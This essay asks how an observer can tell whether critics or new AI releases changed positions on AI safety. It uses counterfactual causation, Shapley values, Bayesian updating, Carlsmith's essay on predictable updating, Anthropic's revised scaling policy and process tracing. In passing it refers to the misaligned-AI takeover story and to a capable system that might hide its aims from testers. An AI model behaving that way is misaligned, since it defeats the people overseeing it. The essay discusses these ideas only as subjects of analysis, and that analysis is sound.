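# Did Critics or New AI Developments Change Positions on AI Safety? How an Observer Can Tell

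## What is at issue when a position on AI safety changes?

AI safety is the field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of what it studies does not exist yet, so people in the field hold positions on things that nobody can yet observe, such as how suddenly AI will advance, how hard it will be to give a machine the goals that people want it to have, and when machines will match people at most kinds of work. Many of these positions have changed since 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Critics had argued for many of the changes, but during the same years companies were building language models, programs that learn to predict text, which turned out far more capable than most researchers had expected. When a position changes after both a critic's objection and the appearance of a new model,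 an observer has no obvious way to tell which one led to the change.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the technique behind current AI), has described both influences on his views. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a preprint of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of superhuman machines. He followed the argument intellectually and became more aware of the risk, but the book did not change his fundamental beliefs. When David Remnick asked him in a WNYC Studios interview why so many people were suddenly worried, he pointed to ChatGPT and GPT-4. He said most AI researchers had expected that level of competence to take perhaps 10 or 20 years, and human-level intelligence perhaps 50.

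The models only partly explain this change. They showed that AI had become competent earlier than expected, but concluding that it was dangerous took an argument, and Bengio had already met one in Russell's book. Other people saw less significance in the same releases. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio mentions many debates with his friend Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, whose views on some of these questions are very different.

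### The early case and its critics

In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo attributes the early case for AI risk to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On their view, a superintelligent machine will act as though it were maximising a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes), because acting otherwise would be irrational. They hold that nobody can write down a function that captures what humans value, and that a machine that pushes hard to maximise any other function will seize control and leave little that people care about. They also expect the machine to pass from human level to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to notice and correct the mistake.

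By January 2019, when Ngo wrote, people who took the subject seriously had challenged several parts of this. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the relevance of utility maximisation, and Shah suggested the looser idea of goal-directedness instead. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano rejected the sudden jump. A year and a half later, the researcher Ben Garfinkel went through the classic arguments at length in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The interview covered the "brain in a box" picture, in which a single very capable system appears in a world otherwise much like today's.

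Other critics reject the emphasis on extinction. According to the newsletter Obsolete, AI ethics researchers often argue that talk of extinction exaggerates what AI can do and that the harms of existing systems deserve the attention instead.

The early case still has many adherents. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. These are minimum counts, because not every interview covered every topic. The sample is also skewed in two directions, because everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously and nobody from MIRI was available.

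Three releases by the company OpenAI come up throughout the dispute. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The interviews began in the same month as GPT-4's release, so they cannot show what the same people thought before it.

### Criticism, development and revision

A *criticism* here is an argument or error report, directed at a position or its holders, that gives a reason to revise the position. Examples are Hanson's case against a sudden jump and a reader's report of a flaw in the model behind AI 2027, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress. A *development* is an event in AI itself, such as a model release or a benchmark result. A *revision* is a change in what a person or group claims, how confident they are, or the reasons they give. The definition includes reasons because people often keep a conclusion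 but change their argument for it.

Criticisms often use developments as premises, which makes the two hard to separate. Alex Turner, one of the two interviewees who rejected the takeover story, argued that its assumptions no longer hold. The story had led people to expect machines that misread every request, like a genie that grants wishes too literally. Language models usually need only a few words to do what the user had in mind. Turner's argument is a criticism, but he could not have made it in 2015, because its main premise is the behaviour of models that nobody had built yet. A listener persuaded by him would be responding both to that behaviour and to his explanation of how it bears on the takeover story.

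Developments can also mislead people. Another interviewee, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that everyone was excited about at the time. Now that language models have the attention, people expect them to scale all the way to general intelligence, and Filan worried that they may be making the same mistake. Someone who changes position after an impressive new system appears may have learned from it or may be following fashion, and the timing would be the same in both cases.

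### Three ways a field's view can shift

Ngo's essay distinguished at least six arguments for taking AI safety seriously, where he had once seen roughly one. He first treated this as a bad sign, because people who keep their conclusions while their reasons change may be reasoning towards what they already want to believe. A reader who had been involved since the early days objected that many of these arguments were not new. For example, Yudkowsky had already worried about flaws in human values in his early proposals, but later writers gave those worries less space. Ngo apologised, said he would rewrite the passage, and set out more carefully what he thought had changed over the previous decade.

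Ngo named four shifts. Researchers worried more about how to load a chosen goal into a machine at all. They talked less about an AI rewriting itself and more about what happens as hardware scales up, and more of them expected a gradual takeoff. They took more seriously the problem of aligning systems built with existing methods. They had also heard substantial criticism of the claim that a rational machine must be a maximiser. Ngo added that he was a newcomer and might be wrong about any of these.

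He then offered three explanations, which can all be true at once. In *conversion*, members change their minds. In *replacement*, the original proponents keep their views, but their arguments attract new people with different views. In a *change of emphasis*, the same people hold much the same views but present them differently, perhaps because they had been misunderstood or had overstressed one part. Ngo said he would be surprised if any one of these accounted for all four shifts.

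Replacement is the easiest of the three to miss. Suppose a field has 20 members who all expect a sudden jump in AI capability. Thirty newcomers join, and 24 of them expect gradual progress. The share who expect a jump falls from 100% to 52%, although nobody has changed their mind. A critic comparing surveys from before and after might reasonably but wrongly conclude that they had persuaded someone.

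Another participant in the discussion thought that the move away from self-improvement was mostly a change of emphasis, prompted by progress in AI. Successes at narrow tasks had made it easier to believe that engineers could build every component of a superintelligence directly, so explanations of how one might arise no longer needed an AI that builds most of it. On that reading, almost nobody changed position. The claim is plausible, but it is one person's impression.

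### Why uptake is more than change after criticism

In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), the philosopher of science Helen Longino explains how a community ought to treat its critics. She starts from the observation that data never single out one theory. Data may consist of correlations, for instance, while the hypothesis is about causes, and only a background assumption connects the two. People rarely see their own background assumptions, so they need criticism from people with other points of view, which works as a check provided the community has certain features. AI safety depends on such assumptions more than most fields do, because the behaviour of today's systems is evidence about a future superhuman one only if the two are alike in the relevant way.

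Longino lists four features:

1. *Venues.* The community has publicly recognised forums in which people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. In AI safety, web forums and their comment threads do much of this work.
2. *Uptake.* The community does more than tolerate dissent: its beliefs and theories change over time in response to criticism.
3. *Public standards.* Members judge theories by standards that anyone can see. The standards oblige members to attend to criticism that bears on their goals, and they also limit which criticisms members have to answer. People can criticise the standards too.
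4. *Tempered equality of intellectual authority.* Consensus comes out of a dialogue that includes all relevant perspectives, and nobody gets it by power or by shutting dissenters out. Longino does not mean that everyone has equal authority on every matter whatever their training or record.

The second norm requires a community's beliefs to change because of criticism. Longino's phrase in 1996 was "in response to". Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025), requires belief to change in a way that is "sensitive to" the critical discussion. Suppose a community hears an objection to its position in 2018, ignores it, and gives up the position in 2023, after GPT-3 and GPT-4 arrive. If it would have made the same change without the criticism, it has not taken up the criticism, even though its beliefs changed in the direction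 the critics wanted.

A community can also take up a criticism and keep its conclusion, by responding with new data or a better argument. The pattern that first alarmed Ngo, in which a conclusion stays the same while the reasons for it change, can therefore result from either honest uptake or motivated reasoning. Changes in confidence can help distinguish the two. If people relied heavily on an argument and concede that it fails, their confidence in the conclusion should drop until they find independent support for it. People whose confidence never changes were probably not relying on the argument.

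Critics must also take account of the answers they get, according to a later formulation by Longino that Hicks quotes in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*. A critic who still attacks the 2014 version of the case for AI risk, and ignores how its defenders have since restated it, falls short of this norm as much as a defender who ignores the critic.

It is hard to establish whether uptake has happened. Hicks's example is hereditarianism, the attempt to explain racial disparities by innate biological differences. Deciding whether hereditarians have answered even two well-known technical objections would take a lot of time and specialist knowledge. Hereditarians could then dispute which studies the judge had counted and how the judge had defined uptake, and they already claim that it is their opponents who fail to respond. Even the short thread under Ngo's essay is hard to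 classify. Ngo apologised for how his passage came across and promised to clarify what he had meant, but he also argued that conversion and replacement would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. A participant who disputed this later said that he had misread Ngo. An observer could count the exchange as uptake or as a misunderstanding that was cleared up.

### What hangs on the answer

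Most technologies improve by trial and error. Engineers learned from early aeroplane crashes, and society judged the benefits worth the harm. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports that some experts think AI is different because an error in the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as capable as people across most tasks) could be a global disaster. If they are right, a community that revises its views only when events force it to will learn the most important lesson too late. Adam Gleave, one of the interviewees, sees the value of AI safety in noticing problems that others miss because the evidence is not yet obvious. People can notice such problems only if arguments can change their minds.

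Not everyone accepts the premise. If progress is gradual, people may learn from smaller, less harmful failures first. Ajeya Cotra, another interviewee, hoped for tests that would show a trend from GPT-4 towards danger at GPT-7 while developers still had time to act. Learning from developments would then be good enough for many purposes. So how much it matters whether arguments or events change people's positions depends partly on whether AI progress comes in sudden jumps, which is itself in dispute.

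The answer also matters for trust. Outsiders cannot check most technical arguments about AI, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry notes that even scientists accept many of one another's results, and many critiques of those results, without checking them. A community's record of changing its positions for good reasons gives outsiders some reason to rely on it on questions that events have not settled, such as whether a very capable system would hide its aims from the people testing it.

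An observer can mistakenly credit critics with a change that a model release produced. The observer then believes that the field corrects itself through debate, and relies on its consensus even on questions where nothing has tested it. Researchers who share this belief may run fewer experiments than they should, thinking that discussion will catch their errors. The critics gain a reputation for influence and may get a more respectful hearing on unrelated questions. They may still deserve credit for having been right, even though they didn't cause the change. Nothing exposes the mistake until something happens that the field failed to foresee.

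The opposite mistake is to credit a release with a change that critics produced. It leads people to think that arguing is pointless, so policymakers wait for a demonstration before they act, and funders stop paying for the slow work of checking other people's models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of biology David Hull held that scientists work for recognition. If he is right, fewer people will look for errors when the recognition for a correction goes to the next product launch. An observer who makes this mistake will also discount the field's present views too heavily, treating positions that have survived serious criticism as though nobody had examined them.

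A community can be too easy to persuade. Kevin Zollman's mathematical models of research communities suggest that when everyone hears from everyone, the group has a real chance of settling permanently on the wrong hypothesis, while groups that communicate less do better but take longer. Later work by Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner found that this effect almost disappears with more members or a wider gap between the options, so the models are weak evidence about any actual field. They are still a reason not to treat quick agreement with a critic as good in itself, especially in a field that some of the 17 interviewees called too insular and short of independent thought.

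Mistaking one kind of shift for another can do harm. An observer who takes a change of emphasis for a conversion will think the old argument has been defeated, and may stop preparing for a danger that its proponents still believe in. An observer who takes a conversion for a change of emphasis lets those proponents claim they held the new view all along, and people keep trusting an argument that failed. An observer who takes replacement for conversion will miss that the founders and the newcomers still disagree. A government could then consult one group, assume it had heard the whole field, and set policy on a question the field has not settled.

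## What does it mean to say that criticism caused a change?

People who say that criticism changed a position usually mean that the position would have stayed the same without it. Lawyers call this the "but for" test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it as perhaps the most common test of causation in tort law, the law of compensation for harm. To apply it to AI safety, an observer imagines that the critics had kept quiet while everything else went ahead, and judges whether positions in the field would still have changed.

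The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), his theory holds that one actual event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. To judge what would have occurred, Lewis considered the possible worlds (complete ways things might have gone) that are most like ours but lack the supposed cause. In practice, the observer imagines history unchanged until just before the cause, removes the cause, and works out what would have followed.

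Keeping the earlier history fixed prevents a common mistake. Suppose a company releases a powerful model in March, a critic writes an essay about it in April, and a research group revises its position in May because its members have tried the model. None of them has read the essay. The revision did not depend on the essay, because without the essay the model would still have been released in March and the group would still have revised its position. The mistake is to reason that if the essay had never appeared, there must have been no model to write about, and therefore no revision. Lewis called this kind of backward inference backtracking and excluded it.

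Positions often shift by degrees, and luck affects who reads what, so a yes-or-no test is too crude for many cases. Lewis also had a version for chance events, which counts something as a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. Suppose a critic raises a group's chance of revising its position from 10% to 70%. If the group revises, the critic counts as a cause, even though the group might have revised anyway.

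### When either cause would have been enough

The "but for" test fails when a second cause would have produced the same effect. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator. A shoots and kills him, and B, seeing A pull her trigger, doesn't fire. A obviously caused the death, but she fails the test because B would have killed the dictator if she had not been there. This is *pre-emption*, in which one cause operates and prevents the other from operating. If both had fired and their bullets had struck at the same moment, this would be *overdetermination*. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes the standard usage, in which causes of this kind contribute to an effect without being necessary for it.

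Lewis dealt with pre-emption by tracing the steps between cause and effect. The death depended on A's bullet being in the air, because B had given up by then. The bullet's flight in turn depended on A taking aim. No similar chain leads from B to the death. Lewis set simultaneous shots aside because he thought people have no clear judgement about them.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more general method in *Causes and Explanations*. The analyst writes down the variables and how each depends on the others, and may then hold some of them fixed while changing the suspected cause. Halpern later modified the rule, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses his version, in which anything held fixed must keep its actual value. For the assassins, the analyst holds fixed the fact that B did not fire. The dictator then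 survives without A's shot, so A is a cause. No choice of what to hold fixed makes B a cause, because A's shot kills the dictator whatever B does. A cause can also consist of several events, so if two bullets strike together, the analyst can say that the two shots jointly caused the death.

As an example of pre-emption in AI safety, suppose a critic's memo persuades a group to drop a claim in April, and in June a company releases a model that would have persuaded the group if it had still held the claim. Without the memo, the group would still have dropped the claim by the end of the year, so the memo fails the "but for" test even though the release changed nobody's mind. An observer can still credit the critic by holding fixed the fact that the release persuaded nobody, or by choosing a more specific effect, such as the group dropping the claim in April instead of June. Both approaches need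 evidence about the intermediate steps, such as messages, drafts or a changed research plan, because a record of the group's views in January and December would look the same whether the memo or the release had persuaded it.

### When two causes do more together

Criticism and a development can also strengthen each other's effects. The table gives two invented examples. Each number is a researcher's confidence in a revised view, from 0 to 1, in one of four possible histories.

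| What the researcher encounters | Joint causes | Overdetermination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Criticism alone | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Development alone | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the joint case, the researcher encounters both the criticism and the development, and their confidence ends at 0.80. Without the criticism it would be 0.50, so the criticism's "but for" effect is 0.30. Without the development it would be 0.30, so the development's "but for" effect is 0.50. These effects add up to 0.80, but the researcher's confidence rose by only 0.60. The criticism alone would have added 0.10, and the development alone 0.30. The other 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the test counts it twice because removing either cause removes it.

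The same thing happens with money. *Shapley values* (Nuño Sempere, 2019) describes two donors who each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and is worth 15 units of good. Each can truthfully claim that all 15 would have been lost without them, so their claims add up to 30. Sempere recommends using the Shapley value instead, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game. To calculate it, the analyst considers every order in which the causes could arrive, notes how much each cause adds when it arrives, and averages over the orders.

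If the criticism comes first, it moves the researcher from 0.20 to 0.30, adding 0.10, and the development then adds 0.50. If the development comes first, it adds 0.30, and the criticism then adds 0.30. The averages are 0.20 for the criticism and 0.40 for the development, which add up to the actual change of 0.60. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives a formula for any number of causes. Written as an average over orders, it is

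$$\text{credit}(i)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\bigl[v(B_R\cup\{i\})-v(B_R)\bigr].$$

Here $n$ is the number of causes, and the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $R$ in which they could arrive. $B_R$ is the set of causes that come before cause $i$ in $R$, and $v$ is the change that a set of causes produces. With two causes there are two orders, so each bracket has weight one half.

In the second column, either cause alone would have raised the researcher's confidence to 0.80. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so each has a "but for" effect of zero, although confidence rose by 0.60. The Shapley value gives each cause 0.30. In Sempere's example, Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, so the "but for" test gives neither any credit, while the Shapley value gives each of them half.

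The Shapley value has three weaknesses that matter here. First, it depends on how the observer counts the causes. Suppose the development was two model releases that have an effect only when both have happened. If the observer counts them as two causes instead of one, the criticism's share falls from 0.20 to about 0.17, although the researcher's history is the same.

The method also assumes that every combination of causes could have occurred. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) objects that most algorithms that use the measure to explain machine-learning models give weight to combinations that may be impossible. A criticism that cites GPT-4's behaviour as a premise could not have appeared without GPT-4, so the "criticism alone" row describes an impossible case. The only possible order is development first, which gives each cause 0.30 in the joint example. The criticism's credit rises by half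 because its argument depends on the model.

Finally, the calculation uses only the four numbers in a column, so it cannot distinguish overdetermination from pre-emption. In the example of the April memo and the June release, it would split the credit evenly between the two, even though only the memo persuaded anyone.

More basically, an observer sees only one of the four histories. The researcher's earlier confidence may be a fair guide to the "neither" row, but the observer has to guess at the two middle rows. Forecasters with a model, like the one behind AI 2027, can rerun it with each correction separately and then with all of them, but nobody can check what a researcher would have believed without a particular essay.

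### How an argument can move a rational person

Criticism alone moves the invented researcher from 0.20 to 0.30. This needs explaining, because many criticisms contain no new facts. On the Bayesian account of rational belief, a person gives each claim a probability. After learning *q*, they change the probability of *p* to the one they previously gave it on the assumption that *q* is true. A model release gives people something to learn, but a critic who points to facts that everyone in the debate already knows seems not to.

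The philosopher Clark Glymour raised the same difficulty about science, where it is known as the problem of old evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained a slow shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had established the shift more than half a century earlier. If Einstein was already certain of the evidence *e*, then its probability was 1, and its probability given his theory *T* was also 1. Bayes's theorem then gives

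$$P(T\mid e)=\frac{P(T)\times P(e\mid T)}{P(e)}=\frac{P(T)\times 1}{1}=P(T).$$

So the evidence should have left Einstein's confidence exactly where it was, which is plainly the wrong result.

Daniel Garber replies in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that Einstein did learn something new, namely that his theory entailed the shift. The puzzle arises because the standard theory describes a *logically omniscient* reasoner, who knows every logical consequence of everything they consider. Such a reasoner would see at once which known facts a new theory explains, without anyone pointing it out. Real people do not know all the consequences of their beliefs. Garber finds it absurd to call someone irrational for not knowing the smallest prime above one million when nobody calls them irrational for not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

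Garber also explains when old evidence should not change anyone's mind. If a scientist designs a theory specifically to account for a fact, learning that the theory accounts for it adds no support, because the scientist knew that from the start. Likewise, someone who rewrites their position after GPT-4 to fit GPT-4 cannot then cite GPT-4 as support for the new version.

Philosophers disagree about how to represent this kind of learning in probability theory. *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991) rejects Garber's answer in favour of a different one. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that two more recent proposals like Garber's are either unsound or poorly motivated. To credit critics with a change, we need only accept that people sometimes fail to see what their beliefs imply, and that an argument can show them.

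Suppose a forecaster thinks it 70% likely that companies will keep scaling up their models, and 80% likely that, if companies do, machines will match people at most work by 2040. But the forecaster puts the overall chance of machines matching people at most work by 2040 at 10%. A critic multiplies 0.7 by 0.8 and points out that the overall chance should be at least 56%. The forecaster has learned nothing new about the world, but now has to change at least one of the three estimates to make them consistent.

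The critic's argument leaves open which figure to change, so the forecaster could raise the 10% or decide that one of the other two was too high. Garber finds a similar gap in a rule that only requires people to make their beliefs consistent again, because it gives very little guidance about which beliefs should change. Two reasonable people can therefore respond to the same criticism by moving in different directions. An observer who counts only movement towards the critic's own view will miss some of the criticism's effect.

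The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a correction of this kind in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. In a 2021 report, he had estimated a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, and a 5% chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by then. Together, these implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI were built, so he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. Soon after publishing, he realised that he did not expect to feel that confident in front of a machine that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he more than doubled his estimate of the risk. He allows that new evidence may account for some of the change, but thinks he may simply have been wrong.

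### Should a development that someone expected change their mind?

Carlsmith's essay is about people who become more worried about AI each time a better model appears. That makes sense if the model surprised them. But if they already expected AI to improve and accepted that much better AI would be dangerous, he thinks they should have been worried beforehand.

His example uses GPT-6, which in 2023 was a hypothetical future model. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall figure today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the danger feels abstract before the model exists, so they may guess that a scary smart GPT-6 would put them at only 20%, which gives an overall figure of 18%. When the model arrives and is scary smart, they are shocked and jump to 50%. They had largely expected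 such a model, so most of the jump comes from having misjudged what they would think when it arrived.

In principle, someone could make money from this mistake. Carlsmith imagines a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe happens. The person agrees to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, because they expect it to be worth only $20 to them in that case. If GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, they value the ticket at $50 but must still sell it for $30.

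An expected development can still be a good reason to change one's view, contrary to a looser version of Carlsmith's claim. The person at 42% should rise to 50% if GPT-6 is scary smart and fall to 10% if it isn't. The likely rise is 8 points and the unlikely fall is 32, and weighted by their probabilities the two cancel out. So people can often predict which way their views will move, but the average movement they expect must be zero, which limits how large a likely movement can be. By the same reasoning, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their confidence in something will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

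Some people should even expect to become more worried about something they think probably won't happen. The AI researcher Katja Grace gave Carlsmith the example of a boat passenger who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that a waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill them. Their risk of dying is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. Most likely they will reach that point, see no sign, and raise their estimate to 10%. Someone who expects AGI but thinks it is probably safe is in a similar position, and can reasonably worry more as AGI gets closer. In the boat example, this justifies an increase of two percentage points, but not a leap to 50%.

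The rule helps assign credit. If someone says they accepted the argument years ago and expected models like GPT-4, but their confidence doubled when GPT-4 appeared, at least one part of that account needs explaining. Perhaps the model surprised them, or they had understood the argument without really believing it. Bengio fits the first description, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrived much earlier than most AI researchers had expected. A surprise like that could reasonably change his view a lot.

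One reply to Carlsmith is that people learn by seeing. They hear far more warnings than they have time to investigate, and many predicted dangers never arrive, so it is sensible to wait for an early sign before spending a month on any one of them. Carlsmith's own experience supports part of this. He had worked on AI risk for years and expected language models to improve quickly, yet when he first used the models of that period, he reacted as though a fire alarm had gone off. He realised that he had never pictured simply talking to an intelligent machine, although he had used Siri and could easily have worked it out.

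In Carlsmith's account, which is close to Garber's, he already had the pieces, and seeing the model made him put them together, as a good argument might have done. He regards this as a mistake he should try to avoid. That seems too harsh as a judgement about people in general, since nobody has time to work out the consequences of everything they believe. But lack of time doesn't excuse a confident low number from someone who hasn't thought the matter through. A person who says "1%" and knows they have barely considered the question should expect that figure to be unreliable.

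Seeing something firsthand can also mislead. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane. They should not raise their estimate now, because the fear will come from their phobia and is not evidence about the plane. He also passes on Grace's suggestion that people can hold only some of their evidence in mind at a time, so their estimates swing as they think about different considerations. A release could then change someone's stated confidence for a few weeks just by reminding them of one side of the case. If they can name a consequence they had overlooked, as Carlsmith can, there is better reason to think they learned something.

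### How arguments and developments work together

In the joint example, the last 0.20 of confidence appears only when the researcher encounters both causes. This can happen in at least two ways, which produce the same numbers.

A critic can say in advance which result would matter. Suppose a critic tells a group that its theory implies models will fail at a certain task until some new invention arrives, and the group agrees. If an ordinary, larger model then succeeds at the task, the group knows that this counts against its theory. Without the earlier argument, its members might have found the result impressive but irrelevant. The critic also has to concede something if larger models keep failing. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. He objects that if seeing a result would increase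 a person's worry, not seeing it should reduce that worry at least a little.

A new development can also get people to listen to an old argument. In 2013 Carlsmith laughed when someone at a picnic mentioned AI risk, and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but it did not feel real to him until he used the new models. Bengio had also come across the argument in Russell's book before ChatGPT appeared. In cases like these, people get their new view from the critic but reconsider it because of the release, and they might not have changed their minds without both.

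To tell whether criticism or an AI release changed a group's position, an observer has to look at what people had agreed beforehand. If a critic and the group had already agreed on what a result would mean, that agreement made the result persuasive. If the group had heard the critic's argument and was unmoved, the release probably made its members listen.

Deciding in advance what a result will mean is harder than it sounds. The AI company Anthropic tried something like it in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy set capability levels, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and tied stricter safeguards to each. Anthropic hoped that a model crossing one of these thresholds would also help persuade other companies and governments to act.

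In its February 2026 account of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that this mostly did not work, because the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests alone don't show that it is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

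### Causes that are neither criticism nor developments

Anthropic published that account to explain why it was rewriting the policy. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic and others have reported several reasons for the change that are neither arguments from critics nor events in AI.

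One was the company's *own experiments*. Anthropic chose to support the laboratory trial, which addressed a question the company had set itself, and the ambiguous result helped weaken the public case for the thresholds. The line between such experiments and new AI developments is blurred, because the quick tests that the models passed are much like benchmark results. Still, a group that changes its mind after running its own study has not been persuaded by a critic, and it may not have been reacting to a new model.

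Anthropic also cited competition as a reason for easing its safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organisation GovAI, identifies competition as the main justification. According to the analysis, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead.

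Anthropic also cited politics and cost. Governments had moved slowly and shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth. One company might not have been able to provide some of the safeguards that the old policy envisaged for later models. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers and judged it "currently not possible".

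Williams and Freund add a reason that concerns incentives. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A critic might point out this sort of flaw, but Anthropic's announcement does not credit any critic with the rewrite. The lack of credit doesn't establish that no critic influenced it.

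*Funding* can change positions without persuading anyone. When a funder starts paying for one line of research, people who find it promising join the field, and the average opinion shifts because the field's membership has changed. Money can also affect what an organisation will commit to. A pause would presumably have cost Anthropic sales, but its announcement does not discuss this, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much that mattered.

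The rewrite also shows that a group can revise a commitment while keeping the belief behind it. Anthropic still lists stronger safeguards, but now as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic will adopt them if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. That fits the claim that competition caused the change, although this relies on the company's own description of its motives.

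Part of the change may predate 2026. Williams and Freund point out that the first version of the policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to cases where competitors were about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On that reading, the pledge had always been conditional, and some of what looked like a new position in 2026 was a change of emphasis. Others think the original commitment was stronger than the company now suggests, and some of them say they have lost trust in its promises.

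## What can dates show, and what can they not?

Dates are usually the easiest evidence to find about a change of position, because essays, forecasts and model releases all carry them. They are useful because a cause has to come before its effect. Political scientists use such evidence in *process tracing*, a method for explaining a single event that has no close parallels, such as a war or a tax reform. The investigator reconstructs the steps that led to the event and works out which explanation fits them best.

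### Process tracing

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, says an investigator must first describe several separate moments well, because nobody can explain a change without knowing how things stood before and after it. He then sets out four tests of an explanation, which go back to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in whether failing rules out an explanation and whether passing is enough to confirm it. The table applies them to an invented claim that a critic's memo caused a group to revise its position.

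| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The group revised its position within a year of the memo |
| Hoop | Still possible; rivals somewhat weaker | Eliminated | Someone in the group had met the memo's argument before the revision |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed; rivals much weaker | Somewhat weaker | A draft strikes out the claim that the memo attacked and gives the memo as the reason |
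| Doubly decisive | Confirmed; rivals eliminated | Eliminated | Rare as a single piece of evidence |

Dates mostly provide hoop tests, which can rule out a cause but do little to confirm one. If the group revised its position in April and the critic wrote the memo in June, the memo did not cause the revision. A memo from March passes the test, but so does everything else that happened before April.

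Collier illustrates the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which Holmes has to find out who killed a racehorse trainer. One suspect had been lurking around the stables. He fails a hoop test because the stable boy was drugged with opium hidden in curried mutton, and only a member of the trainer's household could have added the curry. The trainer could not have shattered his own skull, so he didn't kill himself. That leaves the horse, which kicked him. Holmes has only fairly weak clues against the horse, and his conclusion rests mostly on ruling out the other suspects.

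An observer of AI safety can't rely on elimination as Holmes does, whose list of suspects is complete and includes only one culprit. The observer may have left a cause off the list, and two causes may have acted together. In an addendum from 2019, Collier accepts that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) points out that a smoking-gun test doesn't exclude the other explanations either. So proof that a model release changed a group's mind would not show that a critic had no part in it.

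### Likelihood ratios

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would do without the named tests, because evidence always supports an explanation to some degree. They ask how probable the evidence would be if one explanation were true, and how probable it would be if a rival were true. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*. By Bayes's theorem, the odds between the two explanations after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

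$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}.$$

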